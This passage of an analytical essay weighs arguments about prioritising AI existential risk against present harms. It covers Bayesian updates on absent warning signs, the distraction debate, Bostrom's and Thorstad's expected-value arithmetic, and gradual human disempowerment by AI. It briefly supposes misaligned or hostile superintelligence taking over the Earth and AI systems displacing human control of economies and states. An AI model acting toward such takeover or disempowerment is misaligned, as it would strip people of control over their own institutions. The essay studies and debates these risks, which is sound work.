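A critic can avoid the nearness error by arguing that the lack of documented cases makes the danger less probable. Mohamed El Louadi does this in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint dated 30 November 2025. He says the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both rest on a chain of three events: AI begins to improve itself at an accelerating rate, it becomes far more intelligent than people, and its goals turn out to conflict with human survival. El Louadi finds no instance of any of these events, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described the first. When defenders reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, he answers that so long an absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism".

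El Louadi is right that an absence of warning signs can be evidence. A Bayesian update changes a probability in light of new information, and the size of the change depends on how likely that information was under each possibility. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous in the way El Louadi's opponents fear. Suppose also that there was a 50% chance of clear warning signs by now if it is dangerous in that way, that there would be none if it isn't, and that none have appeared.

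In 1,000 imagined worlds that fit this description, AI is dangerous in 100, and 50 of those have been silent so far. The other 900 are safe and silent too. Of the 950 silent worlds, 50 are dangerous:

(10% × 50%) ÷ (10% × 50% + 90% × 100%) = 5% ÷ 95% ≈ 5.3%

Silence has roughly halved the probability of the disaster but has not changed how many people it would kill. Expected harm therefore falls by about half, from 800 million deaths to about 420 million if the disaster would kill everyone. Someone who ranked this risk first because it was a hundred times worse than its nearest rival should still rank it first, but someone who thought the two were nearly equal should now put the rival first.

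The result depends heavily on the 50% figure. If dangerous AI had a 90% chance of showing itself by now, the absence of signs lowers the probability from 10% to about 1.1%. If that chance was 10%, the probability falls only to 9.1%. To justify a large update, El Louadi has to show that signs would probably have appeared by now if AI were dangerous.

Most of the sixty years El Louadi cites are not evidence for or against the theory, because no computer of 1975 could have redesigned itself even if the theory was correct. Only the last few years count, and his evidence for those is more specific. Progress in AI had followed smooth curves as companies added computing power, with no sudden acceleration, and human researchers had invented every major new design. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that self-improvement was under way in 2025, but weaker grounds for doubting that it could begin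 later. El Louadi concedes that the data do not rule out a future acceleration.

Another of his arguments fails. He observes that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a well-known exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, however fast they are improving in other ways.

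The update also depends on El Louadi's premise that nobody had observed the warning signs, which describes the record only up to November 2025. Anyone who uses it now needs to check that premise against 2026, including that year's incidents with AI agents. If a genuine warning sign has appeared, the same method raises the probability. For example, if such signs turn up in half of the dangerous worlds and a fifth of the safe ones, seeing one would raise the original 10% to about 22%.

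El Louadi goes wrong when he turns from probability to priority. His table of risks has columns for the state of the evidence, how soon the harm comes, how tractable it is, and its current impact, but none for severity. He classes job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks that demand immediate action, and misaligned superintelligence as speculative, with a current impact of "none observed". A future risk cannot have a current impact, so an asteroid due in ten years would get the same entry. Three of his four columns favor harms that are near or well documented, so the confusion of nearness with size is built into his method.

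Tractability belongs in a ranking of risks, because spending money on the danger from superintelligence would be pointless if nothing could reduce it. El Louadi rates the tractability of that danger as near zero. But he also says that today's difficulties in making AI systems do what people want are highly tractable, and that standard techniques have sharply reduced failures. He would need to explain why none of that progress carries over to superintelligence. He also rates the concentration of power as hard to tackle and still wants governments to act on it at once, so tractability cannot be what determines his ranking.

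### The distraction argument

El Louadi repeats the claim about distraction as well. In his view, fear of superintelligence diverts funding and political attention, makes the largest companies look like the only people who can keep AI safe, and persuades the public to accept present harms as the price of avoiding an apocalypse. Many critics say something similar, usually in interviews and short articles that leave the steps unstated. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed those steps so that they could test them:

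1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

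One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so he has a stake in the outcome. But readers can easily check the method. For each alleged effect, the authors asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from current harms.

Investment in generative AI did rise, nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They agree that executives are prominent in policy debates, but note that executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. AI companies also talk about present problems. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called the historical inaccuracies and bias in images from its Gemini model "unacceptable"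 and took the feature offline. Politicians kept addressing present risks too. The Biden administration's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. A vetoed bill may have taken as much of a legislature's time as one that passed. The reconstruction also makes the argument depend on four particular effects, when a simpler version needs none of them. If a regulator assigns five of its 20 technical staff to extinction risk, it has 15 left for everything else, whatever caused the investment boom.

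Price gave two different answers to this simpler version. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), an earlier draft of his reply to Nature, Price and Connelly called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, as if they had to stop walking to chew gum. People can worry about two things at once, but they can't spend the same dollar on both. In the 2024 version, Price dropped the joke and granted that limited time and money force choices.

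Brauner and Chan have a better answer. They argue that some work reduces both present and future harms because the two share causes. One cause is that engineers do not know how to make AI behave exactly as they intend. For example, a health system that meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need, and so directed too little care to Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. Another cause is commercial pressure to release AI without enough checks. Independent audits of AI companies could find biased systems now and uncontrollable ones later, so the regulator's five people could work on audits and still help reduce present harms.

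Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on existential risk, and Swoboda and colleagues give an example. Removing biased and abusive text from AI training data makes sense as a way to reduce present harms, but on some theories of existential risk it would achieve little. They conclude that discussing existential risk could cause some distraction, in principle and in practice, but they find little support for the claim that it has caused much.

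For the overall trend, they rely on data that Erich Grunewald gathered in 2023, after that spring's warnings about extinction. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and organisations working on present harms were still receiving money. These data suggest that interest in present harms did not collapse. They cannot rule out that it would have grown faster without the warnings, because ChatGPT led people to search more often for every AI topic. The data also cover only the first months, and foundations and legislatures can take longer than that to change their plans.

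### Three experiments with headlines

Researchers can directly test a psychological version of the distraction claim. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a contrast effect, in which misinformation, lost creative work and threats to privacy seem inconsequential compared with the end of humanity. If this effect is real, people should rate present harms as less serious after reading about extinction.

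Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

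Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the third and largest study, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They rated immediate risks clearly higher than existential risks on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact.

Because the scale stopped at 10, the ratings can't establish that the public thinks extinction and biased software are equally bad. Someone who gives job losses an 8 has only two points left for the death of everyone, so the scale can't capture a thousandfold or millionfold difference. The likelihood question was also biased, because it covered only the next ten years. A person who expected a catastrophe in year 15 would rightly have given a low answer. People rated present harms as more probable in the near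 future, but their ratings are little evidence of which risks they would rank first after thinking about size.

The test of distraction compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. Their ratings of immediate risks changed as follows, on scales from 1 to 10:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact if they happen | −0.42 (adjusted P = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted P = 0.67) |
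| Likelihood within ten years | +0.36 (adjusted P = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted P = 0.71) |

A P value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four P values would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck alone, so they adjusted the values upwards. The drop in perceived impact in Study 2 just misses the threshold after adjustment, but the contrast effect predicts exactly this drop, and a difference between 0.051 and 0.049 is no reason to ignore the result.

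The better reason to doubt the fall in Study 2 is that Study 3, which had more participants, found a slight rise. Study 3's reported figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. A small change in procedure might account for some of the gap, since each person in Study 3 rated every statement, while each person in Study 2 rated only one from each category. In Study 2, the same headlines also seemed to make people think immediate harms were more likely, though the evidence was weak. If both shifts in Study 2 were real, they would push a person's estimate of expected harm in opposite directions.

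The capability ratings suggest that the extinction headlines did not distract readers from immediate harms. In Study 1, people who read these headlines rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm too, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The increase was smaller and uncertain in Study 3. However, Hoes and Gilardi came to distrust this question because its wording mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about the two separately in the later studies.

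The paper's title claims that talk of existential risk does not distract from present harms. The body reports no consistent evidence that it does, which is the fairer reading. Any loss of concern about present harms is probably small among people who read five headlines and answer a few questions straight afterwards, but years of reading such headlines could have a different effect.

The experiments also cannot measure distraction in regulation and research, where it would do the most damage. An article in Scientific American accuses company laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A minister could remain just as worried about biased benefit decisions and still give the only free slot in the legislative calendar to a bill on extinction. Researchers who still care about discrimination could move to another subject because that is where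 the grants are. To detect such shifts, someone would have to track budgets, staff and parliamentary time, and compare them with what would have happened without the warnings.

Such a study would also have to rule out other reasons why people neglect present harms. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI addiction and the loss of skills through reliance on AI, suggests several. Companies work on harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, and on those that affect their profits. Harms that are easy to identify also get more attention than vague ones, such as damage to people's thinking or mental health. *Brainrot* does not yet test these explanations, but none of them involves talk of extinction. If they are right, some present harms would stay neglected even if everyone took Nature's advice.

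### A moderate case for putting the present first

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, makes a more careful version of Nature's claim about budgets. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously and object only to letting speculation about superintelligence dominate the debate. They work on current and near-term harms, such as discrimination by algorithms and false election information from chatbots.

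Critics who say that concern about extinction diverts resources from present harms point to money and political access. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has put $336 million into AI safety research, and a fellowship it paid for placed an adviser with a senator who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction have money and access, but not that work on present harms lost either. The $336 million is a distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to that work, and a donor who cares mainly about preventing extinction might have spent it on pandemics instead. The adviser is better evidence, because a senator has limited attention to give to AI policy, and attention to extinction could leave less for present harms.

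Loi and colleagues also object to estimates of the probability of disaster, which come from polling experts about something that has never happened. They think that multiplying such guesses by enormous stakes makes the results look more precise than they are. That is a sound warning against false precision. But AlgorithmWatch makes the same kind of judgement when it gives nearly all its effort to present harms, which makes sense only if disaster is unlikely, the risk is hard to reduce, or work on it is already well funded. Its estimate is harder for anyone to correct because it isn't written down.

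In their most interesting argument, Loi and colleagues suggest that people who calculate existential risk may favour short causal chains because these are easier to model. They offer a longer chain, in which violations of human rights erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with a threat to its survival. They consider this about as plausible as disaster from misaligned AI, but say that the suspected bias still needs empirical research. If each of the three steps had a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of 2.7%, not far below the researchers' 5%. The 30% is invented, and the total would be much lower if any step were unlikely. But if something like it is right, protecting rights today also helps prevent extinction, and belongs high in the ranking because of the size of the disaster it might prevent.

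There is one more reason to put present harms first that does not depend on how near they are. On a rights-based view of ethics, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, so a government may not neglect people whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud just because the same money would save more lives in expectation somewhere else. The formula for priority does not include such a duty. But people who would die in a later catastrophe have rights too, and some of them are children now. To put the present first on these grounds, AlgorithmWatch would have to explain why a government's duty to someone it is wronging today is stronger than its duty to protect someone from being killed in twenty years. There may be a good explanation, for example that the government itself is committing the first wrong and would only be failing to prevent the second. That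 explanation would cover the government's own algorithms, but not a landlord's rent software or an insurer's refusals.

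## Bostrom's calculation of what is lost in extinction

Nature's editors and AlgorithmWatch put documented harms first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for the opposite ranking in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He measured the loss from extinction by counting all the people who would otherwise have lived, and got a number so large that hardly any other harm is comparable in size.

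The philosopher Derek Parfit had already argued for looking at extinction this way. He imagined one war that kills 99% of humanity and another that kills everyone. The second war causes only about 1% more deaths, but Parfit thought it many times worse because it also prevents all future generations. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and generations of their descendants might follow for millions of years.

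Bostrom put a figure on the loss. To be conservative, he left out space settlement and minds that run on computers, and assumed only that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. With a lifespan of a hundred years, the calculation is short:

1 billion people × 1 billion years = 10¹⁸ years of life

10¹⁸ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million

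The 10⁻⁸ in the last line represents cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. Bostrom wrote that such a cut is worth "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives". That is at least 100 million lives, so his arithmetic is correct.

The calculation counts a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death. Some philosophers think that creating additional happy people has no moral value in itself, so they would exclude nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives from the calculation.

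The 10⁻⁸ reduction is also an assumption, since Bostrom did not estimate that any particular project would achieve it. In the formula for priority, it replaces the probability multiplied by the fraction averted, the two terms that need evidence. His calculation gives the value of such a reduction if someone could achieve it. The reverse error is to conclude from this that work against extinction must be the best use of a donor's money.

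### Why size swamps the other terms

Suppose a sum of money would save 1,000 lives from the invented harm A, which is certain and already under way. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the same money does as much good against extinction if it lowers the risk by one in ten trillion. No one could measure a change that small or rule it out. If a donor expected a reduction of 10⁻⁸ and was too optimistic by a factor of 100,000, the two projects would still do equal good. Ordinary disagreements about probability, tractability or neglectedness therefore can't change the ranking.

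Philosophers call the underlying principle "fanaticism". Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it roughly as the view that for any certain good, and any probability above zero, some prize is so large that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the certain good. In his example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bed nets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria or give the money to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but if it succeeds, it could allow infinitely many blissful lives. Anyone who simply maximises expected value has to fund the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

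Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* uses Bostrom's 2013 calculation as its opening example but notes that Bostrom does not necessarily endorse its conclusion. In 2009 Bostrom published an argument against fanatical choices, based on the story of Pascal's mugging. Huw Price's reply to that story does not settle the matter for a donor, because even if an AI disaster is fairly likely, the chance that one more donation prevents it might be one in a billion.

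People who reject fanaticism usually either ignore probabilities below some threshold or cap how much value an outcome can have. Wilkinson argues that both lead to worse problems. Most people would give up the certainty of saving 1,000 people for a 99% chance of saving 10,000. They would probably also give up another hundredth of that chance to save 100,000, and so on. After 1,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 23,000, and further steps take it below any threshold. To avoid accepting such small chances, a person has to refuse one of the steps, which means turning down a rescue ten times as large because it is slightly less likely to work.

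The ceiling also makes the worth of a gamble depend, oddly, on how many good lives there have already been, because extra lives add less and less value as the total grows. A donor would then need to know how people fared in ancient Egypt before choosing between two charities today. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of this argument against later objections.

Kowalczyk's own argument may be the strongest defence, because it is based on what would be best for each person in danger. A volcano threatens two islands, with one person on the small island and four on the large one. A captain can certainly reach the small island but has only a one in three chance of reaching the large one, and can't try both. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. If the captain heads for the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of being there and surviving.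 If the captain heads for the large island, each has a 4/5 chance of being there and, if there, a 1/3 chance of rescue, so the chance of surviving is 4/15. That is more than 1/5, so all five should want the captain to try for the large island.

Learning the names of the people on each island should not change the answer, because one person's life matters as much as another's. The same reasoning works for any numbers. If a billion people live on the large island and the chance of reaching it is one in 500 million, heading there still doubles everyone's chance of survival.

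The argument is good, but it covers only people who are already in danger. Most of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people will never exist if humanity dies out, so nobody can ask what chance of rescue they would prefer. Applying the argument to them requires the further premise that creating a life is as good as saving one.

Kowalczyk also explains why someone who accepts fanaticism can still hesitate over a particular case. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. That is 1.25 lives in expectation, slightly better than saving one person for certain. But if the expert's figure could be off by even one in 100 quadrillion, the true expectation could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, and the donor can't tell whether donating is better than saving the one person. So even a fanatic needs good estimates, which are hardest to get when the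 probabilities are tiny.

### Thorstad's three corrections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count in full and that people should maximise expected value. But in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that Bostrom and others have inflated the value of preventing extinction by many powers of ten. The journal Ethics published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

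Thorstad's first correction concerns the period over which people count the risk. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a change in cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at any time in the next billion years. But people alive now mostly influence the risk in their own century and perhaps a few after it. If the risk in each century is r, then:

chance of surviving N centuries = (1 − r)ᴺ

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity has about a one in five billion chance of lasting 100 centuries. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk must fall to about 1.8 in a million per century and stay there. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, a small slip that doesn't affect his point.) Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires a risk per century roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many people worried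 about extinction estimate for this century.

The second correction is for background risk, since preventing one catastrophe saves the future only until a different one ends it. Thorstad applies this to a 2017 study in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and used one of their models to estimate that saving a year of life would cost $18 to $50. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money also reduces the biological risk only in this century, as the first correction suggests, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

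Finally, Thorstad objects to counting how many people the Earth could hold instead of how many are likely to be born. Worldwide, women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the number has for decades been too low to sustain the population. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the worldwide average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe wipes out humanity. On that projection, cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ is worth at most 300 lives.

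This last correction is the least certain, because it relies on a forecast that customs and technology will not reverse the decline in births over many centuries. Thorstad gives reasons to doubt a reversal but does not rule one out. He also concedes that digital minds could come much closer to filling the available space if people create them and design them to multiply. The first two corrections do not depend on any of this.

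### Why the level of risk cancels out

In a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of making one century safer. He starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity gains a century's value only if it survives that century.

Call the expected value of the whole future V. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives this century, gains v, and then faces a future exactly like the one it faced before, also worth V. So:

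V = (1 − r)(v + V)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in V gives rV = v(1 − r), and therefore:

V = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v + V, which simplifies to v/r. The benefit is the first quantity times the second:

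(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The r cancels because two effects exactly offset each other. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but the future is shorter because another disaster will probably end it soon.

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, and the future is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 centuries. The gain is half a century of human life, and it is the same for much lower risks:

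| Risk per century | Value of the future | Value after halving this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 49v | 49.5v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 499v | 499.5v | 0.5v |

This reduces Bostrom's result from 100 million lives to 50. In his scenario a century contains a billion lives. If this century's risk starts at 20%, an absolute cut of 10⁻⁸ removes 5 × 10⁻⁸ of that risk, which is worth the same fraction of a billion lives.

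The model also implies that removing one percentage point of risk is worth less when the risk is higher. A project that does this is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Campaigners stress how high the risk is to show that work against it is important, but unless something else changes, a pessimist has less reason to value the project than an optimist does.

Later centuries may be worth more than this one because more people live in them or people live better. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, halving a 20% risk is worth 2.5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, halving the risk is worth 22.5v. These gains are larger but still far below 10¹⁶ lives, and they shrink as the risk rises, whereas with constant value the level of risk cancels out. Even halving the risk in every future century would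 be worth only 5v if the risk started at 20% and each century had the same value.

### The reply that the danger will pass

Constant risk is a strong assumption, and many people who fear extinction reject it. They think humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, because it acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power. On this view, if people get through the next few centuries, they will be safe for a very long time. The philosopher Toby Ord, who holds a similar view, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

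If that is right, surviving this century is worth much more, because it may lead to a long and safe future. *High risk, low reward* gives a formula for this case. Applied to the halving of a 20% risk in this century, it produces these values:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
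| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

The reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, and the value falls back to 0.5v however safe the later world would have been. If the later risk is 1%, a twentieth of today's assumed level, the value is only eight centuries.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown why the risk should fall so far so quickly. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how this would make extinction thousands of times less likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to predict that richer societies will spend more on safety and less on consumption. In his model the danger comes from consumption, but the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from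 asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century, and a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars.

Thorstad sets aside an important argument, Bostrom's suggestion that AI could itself end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This would be the fastest route to safety if it worked, but if the authority had the wrong goals, the result would be a permanent catastrophe.

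Defenders of Bostrom can answer that they don't need to be sure the danger will end. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it ends after two centuries and leaves a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 8.5v, which is 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% case. The objection is serious because few people would feel justified in putting the chance of lasting safety much below 1%.

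But this brings the swamping back. If the later risk in the 1% case is one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the value rises from about 8.5v to about 800v. The answer depends almost entirely on how safe the best imaginable future would be, and no one has evidence about that. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply posted online, mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people. Removing ten zeros from a number that large makes no difference to the ranking, but the same would be true of almost any project that anyone claimed might help.

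Some of those projects could do harm. Technology for deflecting asteroids could save humanity from an impact, but Ord and others think developing it now would be a bad idea, because someone could also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² magnifies the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success. A donor has to know at least that a project is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, and the number of future people doesn't show which is more likely.

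Large stakes can justify a high priority even on much more modest assumptions. If the risk is constant and each century has ten billion lives, halving this century's risk saves five billion lives in expectation. If that took a trillion dollars, each life would cost $200, compared with about $5,000 for a life saved with bed nets. The comparison only shows the scale, since bed nets could not absorb a trillion dollars. If the trillion cut the risk by only 1%, each life would cost $10,000, more than with bed nets. For someone who counts only people now alive, the level of risk also matters, because halving a 20% risk saves ten times as many of them as halving a 2% risk.

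## Gradual disempowerment as a catastrophe built from ordinary incentives

Bostrom and Thorstad disagree about how much lowering the risk of extinction is worth, but neither man's calculations specify what might cause it. Most people who fear extinction from AI picture a sudden event, which makes the ordinary harms AI already does look like a lesser kind of problem. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that Timnit Gebru's worries about the ethics of AI were different from his and not "existentially serious". He may be right about any single biased program, but a harm's familiarity is no evidence of how large it can grow. Assuming that a familiar harm must stay small is the second form of the reverse error.

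Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how such harms could grow into a permanent catastrophe. They argue that humanity could lose control of its civilisation without any sudden jump in what AI can do and without any AI plotting to take over. Companies, governments and individuals would only have to keep following their incentives to hand work to machines when machines do it better or more cheaply.

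### Why institutions have served people

Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these systems have never been able to work without people, so whoever runs them has had to keep people alive, trained and willing to cooperate.

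In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Businesses produce what people want because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave few tasks for them to move to. A company that kept its human staff would be slower and more expensive than competitors that used AI. Young people would stop training for careers they expected AI to take, which would give companies even more reason to replace human workers.

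People could lose influence this way without becoming poor. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of income that goes to people falls from all of it to a fifth. People then earn twice as much but control only a fifth of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because companies that run AI outbid them for land and energy. If food and housing became five times as expensive in the same economy, people could buy only 40% as much of either as before, even with twice the income.

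Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and often to grant them rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If taxes on AI companies pay for the government and machines do the policing, those reasons disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which rely on oil or similar income and can more easily ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them.

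"Gradual Disempowerment" treats culture as ideas and customs that spread or die out. The spread of a harmful ideology has always been limited, because a community it ruined could no longer pass it on. If AI systems create and spread most of a culture, an idea could keep spreading even while the people exposed to it do badly. An early, mostly harmless case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A short prompt could then bring out much the same character in models from other companies.

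### How the three could fail together

If AI takes people's wages, the government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the government instead. Citizens who live on state payments and contribute no taxes would have little to bargain with, and the government would have economic power over them. Companies can also use their money to influence the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers would have the same motive.

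Connections between the economy, culture and the state can make it much more likely that all three stop serving people. As an invented example, suppose each has a 20% chance of failing in this way. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. Now suppose that culture has a 60% chance of failing if the economy fails, and that the state has a 60% chance of failing if both of the others do. The chance that all three fail is then 20% × 60% × 60%, or 7.2%, even if each system's overall chance of failing is still 20%.

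But the same connections can also help people. A responsive government can break up a monopoly, and a free press can expose a corrupt government. Kulveit and colleagues show that harmful influence can spread from one system to another, but not that it spreads more easily than helpful influence.

They also don't put a number on the risk themselves, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He thought this would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is one person's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

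### Catastrophes that build up

Kasirzadeh separates two kinds of existential risk from AI. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares the second kind to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

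Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war. A society not already weakened in these ways might have repaired the grid and recovered.

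Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but those economies recovered, so it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes a more modest claim that doesn't depend on a collapse. It argues that the AI of 2022 could already be a risk factor, meaning something that makes other catastrophes more likely or makes people less able to respond to them. War between great powers is the usual example of a risk factor, because it could push countries to use nuclear or biological weapons. In the case of AI, social media companies use it to rank posts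 to maximise revenue, which helps false stories spread, and a misinformed public is less likely to accept vaccines or quarantine in a pandemic. Competition between countries or companies also tempts AI developers to neglect safety.

They do not estimate how large these effects are, but even a small one could matter. If misinformation raises the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone from 1% to 1.1%, it adds eight million expected deaths among people now alive. Counting only the direct harm of false posts would miss nearly all of those deaths.

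All this upsets a comparison that puts near, modest corporate harms on one side and distant, enormous agent risks on the other. A corporate-amplification harm can begin now and have its worst outcome much later:

| Stage | Nearness | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies use AI to raise rents or refuse claims | Already happening | Court and government records | Local |
| Most people's work loses its value | Date disputed | Economic models and forecasts | Catastrophic |
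| People permanently lose influence over economies and governments | Later still | Argument and historical comparisons | Existential |

None of these stages requires an AI to disobey anyone or seize power. But the records behind the first row do not establish the third, so the links between them need separate evidence.

### Which links have evidence

There is good evidence that companies use AI against their customers' interests when doing so is profitable, and that large companies can resist governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report that the two sides eventually reached an agreement, so the government had some power too.

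The economic link had hardly begun when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. They describe the share of American income that goes to workers as remarkably stable. If their forecast is right, a large and lasting fall in that share should be one of the first signs. They also suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

Some of the loss could come before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants pull a team's work away from what people would value on their own, and the team still wins because it is faster, important work drifts away from human values even though a person does it. This mechanism is plausible, but it is still a prediction about the economy.

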